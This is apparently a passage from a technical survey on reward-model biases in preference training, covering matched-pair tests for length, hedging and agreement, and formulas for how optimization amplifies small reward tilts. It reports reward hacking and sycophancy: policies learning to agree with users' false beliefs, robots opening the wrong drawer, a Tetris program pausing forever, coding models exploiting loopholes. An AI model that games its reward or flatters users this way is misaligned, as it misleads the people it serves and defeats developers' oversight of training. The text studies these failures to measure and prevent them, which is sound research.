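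Developers can also change the training data so that the shortcut stops working. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS, about 8% of MultiNLI's size, and most of the failures disappeared. BERT's score on the ordinary test barely changed (from 84.1% to 84.4%), but the simplest model, which ignores word order, fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. In another experiment, they left out the passive sentences labeled as entailment but kept similar ones labeled as non-entailment. BERT then got all the omitted kind wrong, probably because it had learned that passive premises never entail anything.

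Filtering out examples that contain a shortcut can create the opposite shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. They recommend balancing the cue across the labels instead. Similarly, deleting every preference pair that the longer answer won would teach a reward model that shorter is always better.

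Mirroring removes agreement with the user as a shortcut. With small changes of wording, the two answers about the shed can both suit two prompts, one from a user who thinks lightning never strikes twice and one from a user who thinks it can. The accurate answer should be preferred for both prompts, but it contradicts the first user and agrees with the second, so agreement no longer predicts the label. A reward model that knew about lightning could still choose correctly without reading the prompt, but it would be using knowledge rather than a shortcut. Other cues may still predict the label, such as length if the accurate answer is always longer.

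Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to reward models. *RRM* (2024) argues that standard training cannot separate signals that depend on the prompt from artifacts that don't, and adds training pairs to break the link between artifacts and preferences. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) treats length, varied vocabulary, sentiment and sycophancy as shortcut features and measures them during training.

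### Where the comparison with benchmarks fails

An NLI model only labels the sentences it receives, so the test set fixes how often a shortcut can mislead it, but a policy produces more of whatever scores well. Suppose 5% of prompts contain a false belief, and the reward model prefers agreement on all of them but is right everywhere else. It is then 95% accurate against careful labels. If the base policy agrees with the false belief in 20% of its answers to those prompts, 1% of all its answers endorse one. Best-of-8 selection raises the 20% to 83%, as in the earlier calculation, and the 1% to about 4%, although the reward model's accuracy has not changed. The baselines and challenge sets described here were designed for models that only classify, though Geirhos and colleagues include reward hacking among their cases, such as a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing.

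Some surface features are also more informative than the comparison suggests. The word "nobody" in a hypothesis has no bearing on what the premise says, whereas longer answers are often better informed. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges this limitation of its own attempt to remove length bias, and notes that users sometimes ask for long answers. When Yang and colleagues trained a judge to ignore length and the writing model's record, its score fell to 50.5, about chance. They acknowledge that this may have removed real quality differences along with style. A high score from a length baseline therefore doesn't show that labellers like padding. Testing that requires matched pairs of answers that differ in length but not in content.

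## Testing a reward model with matched pairs of answers

A matched-pair test changes a single feature of an answer, such as its length, without changing its correctness, and compares the reward model's scores for the two versions. If the longer version scores higher although it contains nothing new, the reward model rewards length itself.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on five reward models. Four are recent and score well on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The fifth, from 2023, uses an older language model called DeBERTa.

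| Feature | What the testers change | What an unbiased model does |
|---|---|---|
| Length | They rewrite a correct solution at two to three times its length | Prefers it to a wrong solution as often as before |
| Hedging | They begin the answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" | Ranks direct correct ≥ hedged correct ≥ hedged wrong ≥ direct wrong |
| Agreement | They add the user's own guess to the question | Prefers the correct answer whatever the user guesses |
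| Answer order | They move the correct option within the question's list | Picks it equally often in every place |

The size of a bias is the average, over many prompts, of

r(prompt, answer with the feature) − r(prompt, same answer without it)

Reward models score answers on different scales. On RewardBench 2, the average gap between good and bad answers ranged from 2.8 to 20.2 points across the four recent models, so a one-point bias could be serious in one and trivial in another. The share of pairs in which the answer with the feature scores higher is easier to compare across models. *DynaCF* (2026) also measures whether the bias changes which answer scores higher. It removes padding or formatting from the preferred answer, leaves the rejected answer unchanged, and records how much the score gap changes and whether the rejected answer now scores higher.

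### Results for five reward models

All figures are percentages except the loss from hedging, which is in percentage points.

| Reward model | Correct solution beats wrong one | Same, with the correct solution lengthened | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Sides with the user's wrong guess | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 | 26.4 |
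| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 | 69.8 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 85.4 |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 | 79.8 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 | 89.4 |

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of length on school maths problems, because a solution can be made longer without becoming less correct. A small language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong one (184 words) for each problem. The same model then expanded the correct solution to about 477 words.

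The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones at ordinary lengths, but it picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was long. Alone, the 84% figure would look like skill at maths. A fuller test would also include pairs in which the wrong solution is longer, so that a bias toward length lowers accuracy.

The four recent models have the opposite bias and lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution was long. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. This is plausible but unproven, because they did not compare the same models with and without the curation. The long rewrites may also contain repetition that deserves a slightly lower score, but repetition hardly justifies scoring a correct solution below a wrong one.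 On ordinary RewardBench 2 answers, these four models' scores tend to rise with length (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47), so a developer who checked only that correlation would have wrongly concluded that the models are biased toward long answers.

**Hedging.** The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer opened with a hedge and the wrong one did not. Fein and colleagues also compared hedged and direct versions of the same wrong answer on four sets of questions. The hedged version should score higher, since the answer is wrong, but it did so more than half the time in only one of the 20 combinations of model and question set. On school maths, Skywork Llama 8B scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one 73.5% of the time, although in some of those cases it would have scored the wrong answer higher even without the hedge.

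The ideal ranking assumes that the reward model knows which answer is right. Suppose it gives an answer a probability p of being right, and that a hedge costs c points on a right answer and earns g points on a wrong one. It should then prefer the hedged version when

p < g / (c + g)

or below 50% if c and g are equal. A model that prefers a direct wrong answer may therefore simply believe the answer. To separate ignorance from bias, Fein and colleagues looked at the questions where each model had scored a wrong answer above the correct one. The model presumably doubted the correct answer there, so it should often have preferred the hedged version of it. Skywork Llama 8B still preferred the direct version in 87–100% of cases, depending on the question set, compared with 93–100% where it had ranked the answers correctly. Its dislike of hedging hardly depended on its own doubts.

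Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias with a simpler cue. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to one copy of an answer and "Confidence: 2" to another. Every reward model they tested tended to score the high-confidence copy higher, even when RewardBench marks the answer as the worse of a pair. Only these worse answers are informative, because a low rating on a good answer is a mistake, though even the worse answer of a pair may be fairly good. The prompts also included a request for a confidence rating. Without that request, the bias was weaker but still present, so its size depends on how closely the test resembles normal use.

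The test for agreement with the user keeps the answers fixed and changes the prompt. Fein and colleagues used only questions on which the model scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion. When the prompt included a wrong guess from the user, the models preferred that guess in 24% to 63% of cases.

The user's correct guesses serve as a control. The Allen AI model chose the correct answer 99.6% of the time when the user suggested it, so its 58% agreement with wrong guesses looks like real deference. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer only 60% of the time, even when the user suggested it. Many of its original successes were probably due to chance, and some of its switches to the user's wrong guess may be too.

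Comparing scores for the same answer under two different prompts can mislead, because Bradley-Terry training determines only the score differences between answers to the same prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that Skywork Qwen 8B gave identical answers higher scores when a demographic detail in the prompt was white or male. This would be harmless if every answer to a prompt got the same bonus, but the size of the score gap also depended on which prompt the answer was written for. A bonus for matching the prompt rewards a policy for tailoring its answers to demographic details.

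To measure the reward for agreement, testers should therefore compare how the reward gap between two fixed answers changes with the user's opinion. Suppose the accurate answer about lightning scores 3.0 points higher than the inaccurate one when the user believes the accurate answer, and 0.4 points lower when the user believes the inaccurate one. The gaps are then 3.0 and −0.4. Half their sum, 1.3, is the reward for accuracy, and half their difference, 1.7, is the reward for agreement. Because the reward for agreement is larger, the inaccurate answer scores higher when the user believes it.

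**Answer order.** These reward models score one answer at a time, so order here means the order of the options in the user's question. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, and the recent models tended to favour the first. The effect varied greatly by subject. When the question listed its options in a sentence, Skywork Llama 8B's accuracy on school maths differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, its accuracy was the same in both positions.

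### When a rewrite changes more than one feature

Adding a fixed phrase or moving an option changes little else in the answer. Changing most other features requires a language model to rewrite the answer, and the rewrite may also tidy the grammar or alter the tone.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the problem with a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening, but it also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if starting with a vowel had lowered it by two points.

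The researchers correct for this by having GPT-4o rewrite the first rewrite to restore the original opening. They then compare the two rewritten versions, which are both free of typos. Both scored −5.6. Across the whole experiment, the estimated effect of the vowel stayed near zero in this comparison however many typos the researchers added, but with a single rewrite, a false effect grew as they added more. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

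The correction works if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. Length can violate the first condition because expanding an answer may add facts that deserve credit, while shortening it may delete some, so it makes sense to report the two directions separately. The double rewrite still improves on comparing unmatched answers. When Reber and colleagues applied it to leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than the estimate from unmatched answers.

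Matched pairs also reveal only the biases that someone thought to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to search for others. The method generates possible explanations for a reward model's choices in 50 pairs. It keeps an explanation only if the choice contradicts the human preference and changing the supposed cause in both directions has the predicted effect on the score.

### Comparing reward models with people

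A reward model's preference for a feature is not always a fault, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also had people judge their matched pairs. They used double rewriting to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority verdict was the standard for assessing four reward models trained on the Skywork data.

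The reward models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time, but people mostly did too, and the models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness, typically because the models chose the technical or vague version and people did not.

The flattery result shows why developers need to compare individual verdicts as well as overall rates. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the human majority's on 40.6% of the pairs. Some of this disagreement is noise in the human verdicts, since three votes on a close pair could easily go the other way. Language models acting as judges had a more obvious bias. They chose the flattering version 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

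### How training data produce these biases

In the matched pairs, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. The training labels partly explain this difference, because they favoured lists and, more weakly, jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can learn a strong preference from a slight one in the data. The labels explain the preference for vagueness less well. Vagueness had about the same relation to the labels as to people's choices in the matched pairs, yet the reward models favoured vague answers far more than people did. Something that accompanies vagueness in the data may be responsible.

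Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied which labels a reward model learns as general rules and which it has to memorize. They trained the same small model on 25 different subsets of a preference dataset, so that each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five. Their measure is

memorization = P(model picks the labeller's choice, pair in training data) − P(same, pair not in training data)

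If a labeller chose a one-word answer, and the model gives that choice a probability of 0.9 when trained on the pair but 0.4 when trained without it, the memorization score is 0.5. The researchers repeated this on two datasets: PRISM, which has answers from 21 language models, and the English part of Community Alignment. They then used features of the answers to predict the scores.

Reward models were especially likely to memorize pairs whose two answers the labeller had rated far apart. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this wasteful, because a model should handle obvious cases by rule and save its memory for hard ones. It happens partly because the loss keeps falling as the model widens the score gap on a pair it already ranks correctly. In PRISM, the training objective also included the labellers' ratings, which may have strengthened the effect, but the same pattern appeared in Community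 Alignment, where the objective did not include ratings.

The models also memorized details of how the researchers had built the datasets. In PRISM, the most important detail was which language model had written each answer. In Community Alignment, it was a group of less-educated users, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment.

On new pairs, the reward models by default favoured longer or more complex answers, and answers that complied with the request over refusals. These simple rules often match what people want, but the models usually had to memorize the exceptions, such as a short answer or a refusal that a labeller had rightly preferred. The models were less likely to predict a labeller's choice on a new pair when the chosen answer accepted the user's framing without question, so sycophancy was not one of their default rules.

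These associations do not prove what causes a score. The features explained between 33% and 63% of the variation, and five held-out runs give only a rough estimate for each pair. A smaller rerun with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Matched-pair tests must therefore use prompts and answers that are new to the reward model, or it may pass by remembering the exceptions. The default preference for length differs from the length penalty that Fein and colleagues found, which fits their view that curated training data can reverse the bias.

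### Matched pairs in law and compliance

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reverses the design. Each pair in its benchmark, RewardHackBench, contains a good answer and a version meant to keep the same length, structure and tone but add one flaw, so a sound reward model should always prefer the original. The 1,203 pairs cover 13 kinds of flaw, including invented authority, missing steps in an argument and answers to a slightly different question.

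Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers for 784 of the pairs, which cover law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then wrote the flawed versions, and three law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers averaged 1.01 times the length of the good ones. The other 419 pairs come from an existing general-purpose benchmark.

Eight reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 test pairs, but some did much worse on particular types of flaw. One type, hedge stripping, removes caveats that the answer needs. GRM-Llama-3.2 averaged 74% overall but chose the good answer in only 15 of 70 hedge-stripping pairs, and even the best model chose it in only 77%. Larger models were not reliably better. A 20-billion-parameter model averaged 79.9%, while a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 82.8%.

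GPT-5-mini wrote every flawed legal answer, so a reward model that favored its prose would also score worse on this test. Such a preference is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures, since six of the eight models chose the good answer every time for one type of broken reasoning. The failures on hedge stripping are also consistent with the hedging penalty that Fein and colleagues found on quiz questions. They are more serious in legal advice, where the missing caveat may be the most important part of the answer.

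### Why a high benchmark score can coexist with bias

A high score on RewardBench 2 is good evidence that a reward model can pick the best of several ordinary answers, but it is little evidence about the biases in this section. Of the five models Fein and colleagues tested, Skywork Llama 8B has the highest score but the second-largest hedging penalty. When they edited the model's internals to reduce that penalty, using a method explained in a later section, the accuracy lost to hedging fell from 27.1 points to 0.8, while the benchmark score barely changed, from 89.4% to 89.3%.

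A high score also doesn't show that the model checks whether answers are correct. Xu and colleagues found that hiding the maths question changed a reward model's ranking of solutions less than hiding the first half of each solution. The model could rank solutions well by how complete and coherent they looked. Familiar material can also raise scores, so Verhoeven and colleagues recommend benchmarks that hold out whole groups of users or of models that write the answers. They note that scores dropped markedly when prompts resembling common training data were removed from RewardBench 2.

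The answers in a benchmark pair usually differ in several ways, so a small bias is unlikely to change which one scores higher. If the better answer leads by four points on quality, a one-point bonus for confidence won't reverse the ranking. During training, however, the reward model often compares answers from the same policy that are almost equally good, and the same bonus can then determine which one the policy learns to produce.

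## Calculating how much training will amplify a small bias

A small reward for a flaw, such as agreeing with a mistaken user, can greatly change a policy's behaviour. Developers can estimate the change before training from three numbers: how often the base policy shows the flaw, how much extra reward the flaw earns, and the optimization strength β. Shapira and colleagues derive the estimate from the exact solution for the trained policy, which multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(β × reward).

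### From reweighting to a covariance

Take a single prompt in which the user holds a false belief. Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects, and let w = exp(β × reward) be the answer's weight. The new probabilities must add up to one, so the share of agreeing answers after training is

new rate = average of (g × w) / average of w

where both averages run over the base policy's answers. The old rate is the average of g. Subtracting it gives

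new rate − old rate = [average of (g × w) − average of g × average of w] / average of w

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of g and w, which is positive when agreeing answers tend to have above-average weights. The average weight is always positive, so the rate of agreement rises exactly when this covariance is positive. The same derivation works for any measurable behaviour, such as length in words. For a set of prompts, developers calculate the change on each prompt and average the results.

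When g can only be 0 or 1, the result is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the rate divided by one minus the rate:

new odds = old odds × (average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

If optimization is weak, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the change becomes

change in rate ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × tilt

Here p is the base policy's rate of agreement, and the reward tilt is the average reward of its agreeing answers minus that of its other answers to the same prompt. For small β, training therefore increases agreement if the tilt is positive and reduces it if the tilt is negative.

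### A 55% preference that becomes 93% agreement

Suppose the reward depends only on whether an answer agrees with the user, and labellers prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.2 points. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2 × β). If the base policy agrees in 20% of its answers, the odds start at 0.25.

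| β | Odds multiplied by | Rate of agreement | Largest increase in any answer's probability | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% | 1.2 times | 0.003 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 40% | 2.0 times | 0.11 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 65% | 3.2 times | 0.47 |
| 20 | 54.6 | 93% | 4.7 times | 1.27 |

At β = 10, most of the policy's answers agree with the false belief, but no answer is more than about 3.2 times as likely as before. The KL divergence is only about 0.47 nats, and the average reward has risen by 0.09 points, which would hardly be visible on the reward curve.

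When β = 1, training multiplies the base policy's odds by the labellers' odds. A base policy that agreed half the time would then agree 55% of the time, which matches the labellers' preference. Any larger β exaggerates that preference.

Only the product of β and the tilt matters in this example. If 60% of labellers preferred agreement, the tilt would be 0.41, and agreement would reach about 65% at β = 5. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same odds calculation to labels biased by the labellers' state of mind. In the earlier example, this bias turned an even contest into 53 to 47. At β = 10 that would raise agreement from 20% to 45%, though they stress that no one has yet measured the size of the effect in real systems.

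The base rate matters as much as the reward. With the same tilt of 0.2, the rates of agreement after training are:

| Base rate | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

If the base policy never endorses the false belief, training has nothing to amplify, however biased the reward. Shapira and colleagues point out that this prevents amplification on prompts where the base policy is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. For the same reason, training can't repair a base policy that always agrees. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes a related problem called preference collapse, in which a base policy that splits 99 to 1 between two answers can cause the trained policy to discard the minority's preference. Preference collapse occurred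 in its experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

### When the reward also depends on other things

Best-of-N sampling gives an even simpler result if agreement is all that earns reward. As in the earlier best-of-8 example, the rate becomes 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for N = 4. The size of the tilt makes no difference. A gap of 0.001 points would give the same 59%, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers. Shapira and colleagues show that it multiplies each answer's probability by

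N × U^(N − 1)

where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher.

Real reward models also score clarity, detail, tone and other qualities. Suppose these qualities add normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of one point, and the distribution is the same for agreeing and correcting answers. A 0.2-point tilt toward agreeing answers then changes the ranking only occasionally. Best-of-4 raises agreement from 20% to about 23%, and even best-of-1,000 raises it only to about 32%.

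In training with a KL penalty, the extra variation cancels out of the odds formula, because it raises the average weight of both groups by the same factor. Agreement still reaches 65% at β = 10. But the policy now also moves towards every other quality that scores well, so it travels much further from the base policy:

| Other variation in reward | β | KL divergence (nats) | Rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
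| None | 10 | 0.47 | 65% |
| Standard deviation of 1 point | 1 | 0.5 | 23% |
| Standard deviation of 1 point | 4.5 | 10 | 38% |
| Standard deviation of 1 point | 10 | 50 | 65% |

The example in which only agreement earns reward is therefore a worst case for a given KL divergence. A developer who knows the KL divergence a planned run will reach, but not the spread of the rewards, could badly overestimate the amplification.

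Using the actual scores is safer. Aouad and colleagues approximate the trained policy by drawing 8,192 answers per prompt from the base policy and weighting each by exp(β × reward). To estimate a bias this way, a developer would also have a grader mark which answers agree with the user, then divide the total weight of those answers by the total weight of all answers. The estimate becomes unreliable as β grows, because a few high-scoring answers carry most of the weight. If the rewards have a standard deviation of one point, the 8,192 answers are equivalent to only about 150 equally weighted ones at β = 2, and about one at β = 3. Averaging over many prompts helps, but it doesn't correct for high-scoring answers that the sample missed.

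The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. Developers who rescale their rewards before training therefore need to measure the tilt after rescaling.

### How labels produce a tilt

Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, give no direct information about whether labellers favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues therefore define their measure of labeller bias on mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing answer and one correcting answer to the same prompt. If P is the probability that labellers choose the agreeing answer in a given pair, then

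mixed-pair statistic = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

With unlimited data, and preferences that the Bradley-Terry formula can fit exactly, this statistic equals the reward tilt.

A majority for agreement isn't enough to make the statistic positive, because an average of log-odds gives great weight to lopsided contests. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers about the shed are pleasant and beat the correction 60% of the time. The tenth also gives dangerous advice about wiring and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of all mixed comparisons, but the average log-odds is

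0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) = −0.09

The reward tilt is negative, so very weak optimization would reduce agreement, but this offers almost no protection in practice. Above a β of about 0.1, training has removed so many of the dangerous answers that the pleasant ones more than replace them, and at β = 1 the rate of agreement rises from 20% to 25%. A developer should therefore calculate the full odds ratio at the planned β rather than rely on the sign of the average.

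The statistic can also mislead if the formula fits the labellers badly. Labellers might prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues prove that

tilt ≥ mixed-pair statistic − ε / (δ × (1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of two percentage points subtracts 0.22 from the guarantee. That is more than the whole tilt from a 55% preference, so the formula could no longer guarantee that the tilt is positive. It is a worst-case bound, and a reward model with that much error may still have learned the tilt accurately.

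Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the tilt will be larger when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, because a user who believes a false claim will tend to choose the answer that repeats it. The earlier contrast between Chatbot Arena voters and HH-RLHF crowdworkers fits this conjecture. A proper test would give the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to independent labellers.

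### Testing the prediction on reward models

To find out how common a positive tilt is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions with a user's mistaken view added. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and hesitantly suggests that it can. In another format, the user challenges the assistant's earlier answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, using hidden instructions either to support the user's stance or to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

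On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. An unbiased reward model would score agreement higher on about half the prompts, so these models scored correction higher overall, but not reliably. Some of the positive tilts may come from gaps in the reward models' factual knowledge, but the cause of a tilt doesn't affect its amplification.

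The hidden instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the agreeing answers may have scored well for sounding encouraging or assertive, and they did not control for length. The three reward models are also small and fairly old, though Fein and colleagues' tests with wrong guesses showed that newer ones still have the problem.

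The second experiment tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by the sign of the measured tilt and then applied best-of-N to ordinary answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative tilt.

The experiment used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to select the answers, so some agreement between the measured tilt and the selected answers was almost inevitable. It does show that a tilt measured on answers written under instructions carries over to answers that another model writes without them. Shapira and colleagues also found that this language model was more sycophantic after training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, than before. That comparison covers only one pair of models and provides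 little evidence about whether reward tilt caused the difference.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test, in robotics. It used reinforcement learning to train robot policies against reward models that score camera images. In one task the robot had to open the middle drawer. Before training, it succeeded in 17% of attempts, opened the wrong drawer in 14%, and achieved little in the rest. The reward model gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. Since both scored well above the overall average, the rule predicted that both would become more common. Training raised successes by 10 percentage points and wrong-drawer attempts by 11. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of success instead, wrong-drawer attempts hardly changed.

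In a second task, the robot had to stack the right cube on a block. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would amplify errors in only one of three arrangements of the cubes. Errors rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The rule was correct in all nine of their comparisons, seven of which they had predicted before training. The nine comparisons come from only two simulated tasks, so they are not independent, but they test the rule on full reinforcement learning, not just on selection among finished answers.

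The drawer result also shows why agreement can spread even when corrections score higher. Suppose a base policy's answers about the shed are 20% agreeing, with a score of 0.8, 20% correcting, with a score of 1, and 60% evasive, with a score of 0. The evasive answers lower the average score of the answers that don't agree to 0.25, so the tilt is 0.55. At β = 2, agreement rises to 32%, mostly at the expense of evasion. At β = 10, the evasive answers have almost vanished, corrections have most of the probability, and agreement is down to 12%. Tests that compare only agreeing answers with corrections, as Shapira and colleagues' first experiment did, will miss the early rise.

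### Rare high scores can reverse the prediction

The weight exp(β × reward) grows so fast that a few exceptional answers can outweigh a difference in averages. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1 and most corrections score 0, but a small fraction score much higher. If 5% of corrections score 3, agreeing answers still score 0.85 higher on average. If the rate of agreement starts at 20%, it rises to 26% at β = 1, is back to 20% at about β = 1.4, and falls to 1% at β = 3.

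Strong optimization can also increase sycophancy even though corrections score higher on average, if a few agreeing answers are exceptionally well written. The reward distributions that Shapira and colleagues plot for three sample prompts are skewed to different degrees, so this possibility isn't purely theoretical. Developers should therefore compare the top few per cent of scores for agreeing and correcting answers as well as the averages, especially before using best-of-N with a large N.

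### How real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes a KL penalty and training that reaches the exact optimum. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large training runs use no KL penalty at all. Without the penalty, β is infinite, and the formula predicts only where the policy would end up if training never stopped. How far the policy moves toward that point depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

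For such runs, a description of each step is more useful. Many developers use GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The AI company Reflection gives a formula for this process in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026):

speed of growth in log-odds ∝ π × (1 − π) × g

Here π is the current share of answers that show the behaviour, and g is its reward advantage measured in standard deviations of the group's scores. Other variation in the reward raises that standard deviation, which lowers g and slows the growth. Rare behaviours also grow slowly at first. At the same advantage, the log-odds of a flaw in 1% of answers grow about 16 times more slowly than those of a flaw in 20%, whereas the exact solution adds the same amount to both. A run that stops early should therefore amplify rare flaws less than the table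 of base rates suggests.

Reflection measured both quantities on a few dozen groups of answers before reinforcement learning and fitted the formula's remaining constant to a single earlier run. The formula predicted whether unwanted habits, such as needless formatting, would grow or shrink under different reward functions. A related formula predicted how much each part of the reward would rise. Across 318 runs, its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler estimate based on the best of several attempts.

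Predicting when a flaw will take over is harder. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 runs in which small models learned to code in environments with a known loophole. Models that exploited the loophole more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point of exploiting it in half of their attempts. The timing also depended on the order of the training problems, the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and chance. A simulator fitted to ten smaller runs predicted the typical takeover step to within about 11%. Forecasting is therefore possible, but it requires information about the training process as well as the initial exploit rate.

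Chance matters most for behaviours that the base policy hardly ever produces. In a small artificial world, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) finds a threshold in the number of groups of attempts likely to contain a success with the new behaviour. Training finds and spreads the new behaviour above this threshold, but the model keeps its old habits below it. Near the threshold, the outcome depends on chance, so a single trial run can give false reassurance.

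The formula also treats every prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. Following a wrong suggestion earned nothing, so a calculation on those questions alone would predict that the model learns to ignore wrong suggestions. But when suggestions were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of the three runs at each rate produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. One of the three runs at 50% did the same, but none did at 10% or 25%.

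The reward in this experiment had no errors. Agreement was rewarded on questions where the user's suggestion was right, and the habit spread to questions where it was wrong. A developer should therefore measure the tilt on prompts where the user is right as well as on prompts where the user is wrong. A large positive tilt when the user is right may signal a risk of sycophancy, even if the tilt is negative when the user is wrong.

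Soubki and colleagues could still account for the change with a covariance, this time calculated one training step at a time:

change in average behaviour = Cov(behaviour, factor by which the step changed each answer's probability)

Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Adding up the steps reproduced the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.016 on average in every condition. But the factors are known only after each step, so the equation can explain a change but can't forecast one.

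## Checking trained models for amplified biases

Only the trained model can show whether a predicted amplification happened. To check, developers collect answers to the same prompts from the model before and after preference training, and measure correctness separately from approval. One formula connects the two:

approval rate = c × (approval of correct answers) + (1 − c) × (approval of wrong answers)

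Suppose a model is right half the time, and judges approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The approval rate is 60%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that judges approve 60% of them, the approval rate rises to 70%. A developer who tracks only approval will see a ten-point improvement, even though the model is still right half the time.

Evaluators therefore have to check correctness with an answer key, software tests or experts who have time and sources, not quick judgements. A language model acting as judge usually measures approval rather than correctness. In *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo compared pairs of responses with the same wording and preferred the one with bold text 89.5% of the time.

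Before preference training, developers usually train a pretrained model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model is the right "before" model for the comparison, because if the pretrained one were used, habits learned from the examples would look like effects of preference training.

Showing that a bias is an in-distribution exploit also requires counting how often the rewarded kind of answer appeared in the preference pairs and in the starting model's output. None of the best-known cases of amplified bias has all of these measurements.

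### Length

*A Long Way to Go*, whose finding that reward scores follow length came up earlier, also trained policies on those scores. The researchers used PPO on Llama models with 7 billion parameters and three kinds of preference data: human judgements of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and conversations with artificially generated good and bad replies (RLCD). To separate length from everything else, they sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band:

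share of gain not due to length = average gain within bands / total gain

If training did nothing but lengthen answers, a 100-token answer would score the same before and after, and the share would be zero.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Labels that favour the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
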